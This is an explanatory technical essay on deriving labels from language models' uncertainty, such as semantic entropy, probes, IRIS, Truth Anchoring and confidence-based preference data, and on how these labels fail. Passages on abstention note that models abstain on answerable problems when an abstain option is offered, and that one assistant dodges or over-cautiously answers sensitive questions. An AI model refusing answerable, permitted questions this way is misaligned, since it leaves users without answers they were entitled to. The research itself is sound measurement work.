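The "fire triangle" is a teaching aid for the three things a fire needs: heat, fuel and oxygen. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to name one of them. Suppose a model knows all three and has no preference. Each answer then has a probability of one third, and the semantic entropy is

−3 × (1/3) ln(1/3) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

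Every answer is right, yet the entropy is higher than the 0.90 of the sotorasib example, where the model was wrong four times out of ten. In the earlier example of how thresholds move, the threshold for the easier questions fell between 0.33 and 0.90, so "oxygen" would be labeled "false". A model that had learned only about oxygen would give that answer every time, so its entropy would be 0 and the same answer would be labeled "true".

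With N equally likely right answers, the entropy is ln N. If someone asks for a member of the European Union and ten samples name ten different members, the entropy is 2.30. The entropy is also 2.30 when a model makes up ten different answers to a question.

This problem often doesn't affect assistants, because post-training makes them give the same answer each time they are asked a question. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, even those with several right answers. Base models' answers varied more.

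### When entropy is evidence of knowledge

Tomov and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the question, and is the entropy of the true distribution p* over its right answers. Epistemic uncertainty belongs to the model, and is the distance between p* and the model's own distribution p:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)]

Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the two distributions match. If a question has only one right answer, this uncertainty equals −ln p(right answer), which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability.

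They prove two theorems for questions of this kind. One is that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. When a model spreads its probability widely, no answer can have a large share, including the right one. If the model splits its probability evenly among three answers, the right answer gets at most one third, so epistemic uncertainty is at least ln 3.

The other theorem is that low entropy usually indicates knowledge if the model does well on average. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of at least 99% on 60% of questions, and its average penalty over all questions, calculated as in pretraining, is 0.3. The penalty for a confident error is at least −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, so such errors can make up at most 0.3/4.6, or 6.5%, of all questions. That is about 11% of the confident answers, so at least 89% of them are right. This guarantee is less useful for labelling than it looks,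 because a developer needs the right answers to calculate the average penalty. It is also weaker when the average penalty is higher, and the penalty may be much higher on a set of questions chosen because they invite misconceptions.

Both results fail when a question can have several right answers. An even split between three answers is exactly right for the fire triangle, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0, but the same split on a question with one right answer gives ln 3 or more. Tomov and colleagues prove that any answer distribution a model produces could be exactly right or badly wrong, depending on the true distribution. No formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can tell these cases apart, however many samples it uses.

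### How far the methods fell

Testing this required an estimate of p*. Tomov and colleagues reworded questions from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, to ask for a single answer. They then counted how often English Wikipedia states each right answer, using a language model to check the passages. For the fire triangle, they found 31 statements for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The new datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

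The tests used base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the six models, except that the ensemble combines three at a time.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
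|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by similarity of meaning | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeating the question after suggesting an answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probe (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

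Only the method that suggests an answer first was designed for questions with several right answers, and it did no better than the others. The probes failed even though they were trained directly on the estimated epistemic uncertainty. MAQA* is a small training set for a probe, but AmbigQA* is larger than the TriviaQA sample, and the probes also scored low there.

Semantic entropy was less useful on MAQA* with larger models. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. A small model's answers vary mostly because it hasn't learned the facts, but a large model may be giving several correct answers.

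These scores don't translate directly into wrong labels, because the target is a match with Wikipedia's proportions, not correctness. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong, but it has an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.9 by their formula. Its entropy is 0, so its answer would correctly get the label "true".

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured whether models' answers were correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, which people then checked. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one leaves out a detail the model would need. Five models answered the questions, and the team scored 16 uncertainty methods by how well they could be used to reject wrong answers. A score of 0 means rejecting answers at random,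 and 1 means rejecting them in a perfect order, with the wrong ones first.

All 16 methods did worse when several answers were right. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and the score for stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. The models were about as accurate on both versions, so harder questions don't explain the drop. Semantic entropy's 0.429 is still well above random, and labels based on it would keep a good part of their value on such questions.

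When a question was missing a detail, the models hardly ever asked what it meant. They picked one reading and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary wrong answers. Ambiguity can therefore produce confident errors as well as uncertain correct answers.

One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding an ambiguity signal improved error prediction across models, datasets and uncertainty measures. A classifier's prediction of whether a question was ambiguous often worked as well as the true ambiguity label. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes examining a question's plausible readings before any model answers it. A developer could use either approach to remove ambiguous questions before labelling, without knowing the right answers.

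### The answer format can decide the label

Answers to a yes-or-no question can have only two meanings, so their entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the threshold is 1, even a model that guesses at random will always get the label "true". But if a model is asked for one side of the fire triangle and names each of the three equally often, its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, so its correct answers get the label "false".

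Kossen and colleagues saw signs of this in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, many of them yes-or-no. Their probes predicted Llama-2-7B's semantic entropy very well there, even from the model's early layers. They think the probes could do so largely by recognising yes-or-no questions.

Dividing each entropy by the maximum for its format would give the coin-tosser a score close to 1, which would expose its guessing. But an even three-way split on the fire triangle would also score 1, so this correction doesn't help with ambiguity. The developer can fix the ambiguity by asking for all three components. A model that knows them should then give the same list every time, with an entropy of 0.

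### Rare facts and split meanings

Facts that seldom appear in the training text tend to get lower probabilities. Tomov and colleagues cite earlier research that found this link, and base their Wikipedia counts on it. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an obscure question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 6 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.75

The model's best answer is right, but it would get the label "false" in both small question sets used earlier. The model's uncertainty is real here, because most of its samples are wrong.

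A correct answer can also get a low probability because it appears less often than another correct answer. According to the count in AmbigQA*, Wikipedia names Elsa as a princess in *Frozen* 188 times and Anna 91 times. A model that matched these proportions would give Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A rule that accepts any answer above 0.5 would then mark Elsa true and Anna false, even though both are correct.

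Grouping errors can make a model look uncertain when it isn't. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the small language models that usually decide whether two answers mean the same. They used 1,000 pairs of right answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity score was only 0.29. The test was deliberately hard, which may be why the result is so much worse than in the hand check by Kuhn and colleagues. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that these small models also often fail to match "20" with "twenty". If five of ten samples are "20" and the other five are "twenty", that failure gives an entropy of 0.69 when it should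 be 0.

Converting all numbers to digits fixes that case. Hoche and colleagues also trained a replacement for the grouping model, which raised the average AUROC to 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. They trained it on correctness labels from a judge model that had reference answers, using a different dataset from the tests. So a developer can use outside checks on one dataset to improve the grouping, then label new questions from another without further checks.

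### Cautious words and internal doubt

A model that writes "I think it's Paris" ten times sounds unsure, but its answers have an entropy of 0 because they never change. Internal uncertainty is how much a model's answers vary, whether or not their wording sounds hedged to a reader. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which an answer is faithfully hedged if the gap between the model's confidence and the decisiveness of its wording is small.

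Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, which covers many little-known subjects. One reason for the mismatch is that a model may answer "I don't know" in every sample. All the samples then mean the same thing, so the entropy is 0, and a labelling rule that doesn't check for this would count the response as a confident answer.

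In all nine combinations of model and dataset that Ji and colleagues tested, semantic entropy combined with hedging in the answer's wording predicted hallucinations better than semantic entropy alone.

Unprompted hedging alone is a poor basis for labels. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 for separating wrong answers from right ones. If a developer marked every hedged answer false and every unhedged answer true, 36% of the "false" labels and about 40% of the "true" labels would be wrong.

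Hedges also don't have fixed meanings. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated the average internal confidence behind each hedge that 13 models used. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same task and by 0.26 on other tasks. A developer who estimated the confidence behind "probably" on trivia questions couldn't safely use that estimate for medical questions.

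Models can also abstain because the prompt includes an option to do so. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small commercial models logic problems with the options "True" and "False". Adding the option "Unknown" cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, although every problem had a definite answer. Adding a meaningless option such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. The same change made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

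When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked again, the models got about 66% of the problems they had abstained on right. They conclude that the models could answer after all, but guessing alone would score 50%, and a model that knew only a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 67%. Accuracy on the full set was about 79%, so the models did tend to abstain on harder problems. Abstentions would still make bad labels, since about two thirds of the answers marked false would be right.

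Frontier models show similar trade-offs. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less on factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 dodges sensitive political and social questions, or answers them too cautiously, slightly more often than most of the company's recent models.

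### What a learner picks up from these labels

Tomov and colleagues note that a question about medicines for type 2 diabetes has several good answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. Suppose a model assigns these three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and a developer labels answers "true" if their probability is above 0.5. Only metformin gets that label, so a detector trained on such labels will learn to flag the other two as errors, and a model rewarded for "true" answers will learn to stop giving them. This does little harm to someone who wants any one example, but a patient who can't take metformin needs the other answers.

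The label for a disputed claim can depend on how uncertainty is measured. If, in all ten samples, a model answers that experts disagree, the entropy is 0 and the answer gets the label "true", but a rule based on wording might label it "false" because it is hedged. If the samples contain different positions, the entropy is high and even the best-supported position gets the label "false". Training on that label would teach a model to avoid that position.

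Researchers don't seem to have measured this loss in a model trained on uncertainty-derived labels. (*Honesty over Accuracy*, a 2025 paper, reports that models trained with penalties for errors abstain on some questions that versions with lower penalties often get right.) The nearest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who adjusted models' activations during answering so that hedging matched semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, Llama's share of right answers fell from 71.3% to 70.6%, or about 1 right answer in 100. On PopQA, it fell from 23.5% to 21.0%, or about 1 in 9. Mistral's losses were similar. The adjustment also removed about four wrong answers from Llama's PopQA results for every right one lost, and about ten from Mistral's. That may well justify the loss, but the loss was much larger on PopQA, which has less familiar subjects.

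## Semantic entropy probes: detectors trained on uncertainty

Kossen and colleagues trained probes on labels from semantic entropy, then used reference answers to test how well the probes could find wrong answers, so their results show how much the errors in uncertainty-derived labels matter in practice. Despite those errors, the probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when the questions were like those in their training data, and better on other kinds of questions.

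### How the probe works

The probe's input is a hidden state, which is the list of activations at one layer of the model for one token. In Llama-2-7B, this is 4,096 numbers. Kossen and colleagues tried two tokens, the last one of the question and the last one of the answer. The target is the "high" or "low" entropy label, based on ten sampled answers. The probe itself is a logistic regression, which calculates

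P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers used 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers.

These labels were easy to learn. On short answers, the probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a developer could estimate the model's uncertainty without generating an answer.

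The probes also seem to track uncertainty, not just some feature of the questions. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no passages. The choice of threshold mattered little, as splitting the entropies into equal halves worked nearly as well as finding the best one.

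### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For comparison, Kossen and colleagues trained accuracy probes, which use the same logistic regression and number of examples but learn from correctness labels. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ and SQuAD, which draws on Wikipedia passages.

The two kinds of probe performed similarly when the training and test questions came from the same set. Depending on the model, the entropy probe's average AUROC was between 2.0 points below the accuracy probe's and 2.8 points above it (a point is 0.01). When the test questions came from a different set, the entropy probe scored higher with every model, by 7.7 to 10.5 points on short answers and by 2.2 and 6.2 points on full-sentence answers from two 70-billion-parameter models.

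That is a strong result for labels that need no reference answers, because developers rarely know in advance what users will ask. The probes didn't perform as well as semantic entropy itself, which takes far more compute.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that uncertainty is a property of the model, so its activations should reflect uncertainty more clearly than correctness, which depends on outside facts and sometimes on faulty reference answers. Their finding that probes predicted entropy considerably better than correctness supports this. The other is that accuracy probes learn features of their training set. One trained on trivia, for example, might learn that the model is bad at questions about minor footballers, which doesn't help with biomedical questions. An entropy probe may instead pick up a general sign that the model has failed to recall something.

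The first explanation accounts for how easily the probes learn their labels, but not for how well those labels predict errors. The second explanation has better evidence. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other sets of questions. Average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Training on several datasets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models with at least a billion parameters.

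Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset for the averages they report on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy probes trained on a mixture of datasets might therefore close much of the gap. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers to read, while Kossen and colleagues used answers the models had written.

Kossen and colleagues also suggest training on far more questions, which would be easy because the questions need no reference answers. This should make the probes match semantic entropy more closely, including its failure to flag confident errors.

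The quality of the labels varies a great deal. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.76, depending on the model and the type of task. The comparison also includes a semantic entropy probe, but Li and colleagues trained it on correctness labels, so its scores don't show how well a probe trained on uncertainty labels would perform.

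### Right and wrong answers at zero entropy

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined the errors that entropy misses. They tested four assistants with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. For each model and dataset, they trained an entropy probe, a correctness probe, and a score that combines semantic entropy with the correctness probe. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

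| Model | Semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy and correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy was the best single method for Llama and Ministral, and the correctness probe was the best for Qwen. The entropy probe came last for all four models, although on BioASQ it beat the correctness probe for three of them. Each test had only 150 questions, so these figures have a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.045, and the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

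To see what was going wrong with Qwen, Phillips and colleagues plotted each answer's semantic entropy against its score from the correctness probe. Many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy at or near zero. The correctness probe gave these answers widely different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

So Qwen's activations contained some information about which of its confident answers were wrong. Labels from semantic entropy discard that information because they mark all the confident answers "low", whether right or wrong.

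The two signals differ most on misconceptions. Cho and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for correctness probes on the same four models. On three more ordinary sets of questions, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its activations. Some of the probes' advantage on TruthfulQA may come from differences in style that Namjoo and colleagues found between the benchmark's true and false answers.

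### The risk floor

A stricter threshold can't remove confident errors that have an entropy of zero. Suppose a model answers 150 questions, and 60 of the answers have zero entropy, including 12 that are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 60, so 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. Accepting only 30 of the 60 wouldn't help, because they all have the same entropy, and a random 30 would still contain about 6 wrong answers. A developer who can tolerate errors in only 5% of accepted answers would have to reject every answer.

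Phillips and colleagues call this lower limit a risk floor. It was clearest for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where the model was right about half the time. None of the entropy-based methods got the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly every question. When the researchers set thresholds to meet stricter targets, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above those targets.

For a developer labelling data, the floor is the smallest share of wrong "true" labels that any threshold can achieve. Getting below it requires a second signal that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones with the same entropy. Suppose a correctness probe put 10 of the 12 wrong answers in the riskier half of the 60. Accepting only the safer half would then cut the error rate from 20% to about 7%.

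This kind of improvement may not show up in AUROC, which counts every pair of one right and one wrong answer equally, while the floor depends only on the most confident answers. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791. But a measure of the error rate across all levels of coverage (the share of questions the model answers) improved from 0.132 to 0.114, where zero is ideal.

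### Combining entropy with a correctness probe

The combined score is another logistic regression with two inputs, the entropy signal and the correctness probe's estimate. Phillips and colleagues report that adding the correctness probe consistently raised AUROC. Their detailed results support this for the entropy probe, whose average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82 on TriviaQA, with smaller gains on the other two datasets. But the AUROC of full semantic entropy, averaged over the four models, rose only from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA.

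MedicalQA was the clearest exception. For Ministral, adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. The probe alone had an AUROC of 0.569. The models answered only 17% to 23% of MedicalQA's questions correctly, which Phillips and colleagues think made the probe hard to calibrate.

A combination with trainable weights should have learned to ignore a probe that bad. It probably didn't because it was trained on the same questions as the probe. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training questions looks much more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combination gave it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues mention this bias but consider it mild. Training the combination on separate questions would avoid it.

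### IRIS: learning from doubt about each statement

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) introduces IRIS, a method that needs no correctness labels. IRIS asks a model to reason about whether a statement is true and records the hidden state at the end of that reasoning. It also asks the model for the probability that the statement is correct. A small neural network then learns to predict that probability from the hidden state, using it as a pseudo-label.

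Because the pseudo-labels contain errors, IRIS lets the network's own opinion influence its training targets. If y is the pseudo-label and ŷ is the network's current prediction, the target is

t = βy + (1 − β)ŷ

Suppose β is 0.8, the model gives a false statement a confidence of 0.95, and the network predicts 0.40. The target becomes 0.84, which softens the wrong label but still pushes the network towards "true". The training penalty also includes a term that discourages the network from fitting doubtful labels too closely.

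Srey and colleagues tested IRIS with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of statements and compared it with the same network trained on correctness labels. The table shows the share of statements each version classified correctly.

| Statements | IRIS | With correctness labels |
|---|---|---|
| True-False (mostly simple facts) | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions) | 70.6% | 76.7% |
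| HELM (continuations of Wikipedia text by six models) | 68.4% | 77.8% |

Replacing the correctness labels cost almost nothing on simple facts and 6 to 9 points on the harder statements. This is what one would expect if the model's confidence is a good guide mainly on subjects it knows well. (The HaluEval2 averages include an open-domain part where four differently trained networks all scored exactly 93.22%, which suggests that they gave nearly every statement the same verdict.)

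IRIS can also be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, it was 12 points more accurate than a rule that accepts any statement with a stated confidence above 0.5. A model that small probably states its confidence erratically, so similar statements get conflicting labels and the network can average out some of the errors. Averaging wouldn't help if the model were always confident in a misconception.

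The method depends heavily on how a developer measures confidence. When the researchers added "I think the answer is false" to the request for a probability, the model's stated confidence fell to zero on every statement, which made the labels useless. Switching to labels from SAR, an uncertainty measure based on several sampled answers, lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 73.9% on True-False but raised it from 70.6% to 74.4% on HaluEval2. A developer without correctness labels would have no reliable way to choose between the two measures.

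### Truth Anchoring: turning a score into a probability

An uncertainty score such as entropy isn't a probability, and a developer can't tell from the score alone how many answers at a given level are wrong. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Truth Anchoring, a method that trains a small neural network on pairs of scores and correctness labels. The network takes only the score as input and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

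In the thousand-answer example, the network would learn to give every sure answer a probability of about 77%. A developer would know not to treat those answers as facts, but the confident errors among them would still get the same score as the right answers.

Srey and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If p is the share of answers that are right and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness (how much knowing one tells you about the other, in nats), then

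|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

For a model that is right half the time, a score with 0.02 nats of information about correctness can have an AUROC of at most 0.70. Converting the score into a probability can't add information, so the limit applies to the converted score too.

The conversion can still raise AUROC if the original score ranked answers badly. On TriviaQA with Gemma-2-9B, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.41 to 0.61 and cut calibration error from 35 to 6 points. An AUROC of 0.41 means wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones, and the network can learn to reverse that. But Phillips and colleagues measured at least 0.75 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with all four of their models, so some of the gain may come from an unusually poor starting score.

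Individual answers show the limits more clearly. A model asked which element makes up about 20% of the atmosphere answered nitrogen instead of oxygen. Truth Anchoring lowered the answer's confidence score from 0.890 to 0.594. It also lowered the score of a correct answer, "pinocytosis" as a word for cellular drinking, from 0.632 to 0.416. A developer who labelled answers above 0.5 as true would still label the nitrogen answer true, but would change the pinocytosis label from true to false.

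### How many labels the repairs need

Truth Anchoring can improve calibration with very few correctness labels. Srey and colleagues tested it on SciQ, a set of science questions, with a Ministral model and ten uncertainty measures. The table gives the average changes in points. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are improvements.

| Correctness labels | Change in calibration error | Change in AUROC |
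|---|---|---|
| 8 | −18.7 | +2.0 |
| 32 | −22.1 | −0.8 |
| 128 | −18.6 | +4.9 |
| Full set, 50% corrupted | −22.3 | −14.7 |
| Full set, 40% corrupted | −21.1 | −0.6 |
| Full set, 30% corrupted | −23.6 | +3.9 |
| Full set, clean | −26.7 | +5.5 |

Calibration improved by about 20 points even when half the labels were wrong. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network can be well calibrated while giving every answer the same probability, like the model that always reports 70% confidence. Even eight labels give a rough idea of what that probability should be. Ranking is more demanding. On SciQ, it improved reliably with 64 or more labels, and with up to 30% of the labels corrupted. On TriviaQA, it got 7.4 points worse with 8 labels and was still 1.0 point worse with 128.

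The labels must come from an outside check, and a network trained on one set of questions may fail on another. After training on SciQ, Truth Anchoring improved calibration on PopQA by 18.6 points but lowered AUROC by 6.0.

The combination that Phillips and colleagues tested used many more labels. For each model and dataset, they trained the correctness probe on 700 labelled answers and used another 150 to set thresholds. A judge model supplied the labels, so some were probably wrong, but the researchers did not measure how many wrong labels the combination can tolerate.

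IRIS used no outside labels and needed few training statements. With 32 unlabelled statements, its accuracy on True-False was 84.6%, compared with 90.4% with the full training set. When the model wrote the 32 training statements itself, half of them true according to the model, accuracy was 86.3%.

A correctness probe may need far fewer than 700 labels if it is simple enough. Cho and colleagues averaged the activations for right answers and wrong answers separately, then classified each new answer by which average its activations were closer to. With GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, this rule had an AUROC of 0.69 after 25 labelled examples and 0.76 after 100. With Qwen2-7B, it reached 0.907 after 400.

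These figures come from TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, so training on a model's own answers may require more labels. Still, the audit of 200 confident answers described earlier could provide a small training set for such a rule. All 200 answers would have low entropy, so the rule would have to use something other than how sure the model was.

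## Preference data and reward models built from confidence

A detector trained on wrong labels misses some errors. If training uses the same labels to choose which of two answers a model should learn to give, the model may make those errors more often.

People usually choose the better answer in each preference pair, but checking facts is slow. One earlier team spent about $2,000 to have professional fact-checkers check 505 biographies, which took about nine minutes each. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead used a model's confidence to choose the better answer.

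### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A biography contains many facts, so a single uncertainty score for the whole text would be of little use in judging any one of them. Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims and turned each claim into a question. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model then answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

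A biography's score is the average of its claims' scores. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score counts as better. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320 pairs, and DPO trains the model on them.

Suppose the model writes two biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris in 1955 and took up the cello at four. The scores below are invented.

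| Claim | Largest group of answers | Score | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1951 (false) | "1951", 18 of 20 | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| He was born in Paris | "Paris", 19 of 20 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| He plays the cello | "Cello", 20 of 20 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| He took up the cello at four | "Four", 8 of 20 | 0.40 | No | Yes |

Biography A has an average confidence of 0.95 and biography B has 0.78, so A becomes the preferred response. Every claim in B is true, but the model was unsure of one of them, whereas it was confident in the wrong birth year it gave in A. DPO then raises the probability of the whole of A relative to B, including the wrong birth year. A fact-checker with an encyclopedia would have given A two thirds and B full marks.

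Another weakness of the scoring rule is that the largest group of answers doesn't have to agree with the claim. A sample biography in the paper calls Ma a "renowned flutist". If the question is which instrument he plays and all 20 answers are "cello", the false claim gets a score of 1. Counting only the answers that match the claim would lower this to 0. But the same change would give a correct birth year a score of at most 0.10, because 18 of the 20 answers are "1951".

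### Confidence compared with reference texts

Tian and colleagues also built pairs with FactScore, a tool that checks each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer after training on each kind of pair. The starting models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Starting model | Confidence pairs | Reference pairs |
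|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong |

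On biographies, training on confidence pairs removed most of the errors, about as well as training on reference pairs did. But Llama 2 made only 11.3 correct claims per biography after training on confidence pairs, compared with 17.1 after training on reference pairs. One would expect this if low confidence scores for obscure facts teach a model to leave them out.

The medical results are weaker. After training on confidence pairs, Llama 1 made slightly more errors but also more correct claims, so the share of claims that were correct rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%. The same thing happened with Llama 2's chat version.

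FactScore supplied both the reference labels and the final grades, which may make the reference pairs look better than they are. The results for the confidence pairs are also harder to interpret, because all the confidence samples came from Llama 1. When the team trained Llama 2, the stronger model therefore learned from Llama 1's uncertainty rather than its own.

Confidence can also rank solutions to mathematics problems. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the average probability of the tokens in the final answer as a reward. Its main test, RewardMATH, has one right solution and nine wrong ones for each problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right solution the highest confidence 27% of the time. When the same model judged each solution with a "Yes" or "No" instead, it ranked the right one first 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A 32-billion-parameter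 model using confidence reached 40%, better than all the trained reward models in the comparison.

Du and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, which raised its score to 39% after two rounds. They used reference answers to decide which solution in each pair was right, and used confidence only to select the pairs with the largest gaps.

In another experiment, they trained a Llama model on either the most confident or the least confident correct solutions to the same problems. The least confident solutions produced the better model. A rule that marks uncertain answers false would therefore discard some of the most useful training data.

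### Labels that predict one another

Tian and colleagues score each claim separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims and asks a pretrained model how probable each label is when it can see all the others. If yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, the mutual predictability of the set D is

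P(D) = Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

These labels still come from the model's uncertainty, but that uncertainty now reflects how well a label fits a pattern rather than how readily the model would give the answer itself.

Predictability alone has a trivial solution. If every label is "true", each one is easy to predict from the rest. ICM therefore subtracts I(D), the number of contradictions between labels:

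U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance and usually starts at 50. For questions with factual answers, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. (This rule would be wrong for the fire triangle, where "heat" and "fuel" are both right.) For preferences, the rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

Trying every combination is impossible, since even 100 claims have about 10³⁰ possible sets of labels. ICM searches instead:

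1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T).

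T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on, so the search explores at first and becomes stricter later. It keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by 5 when T is 10, and less than 1% of them when T is 1. The search needs about two to four steps per example.

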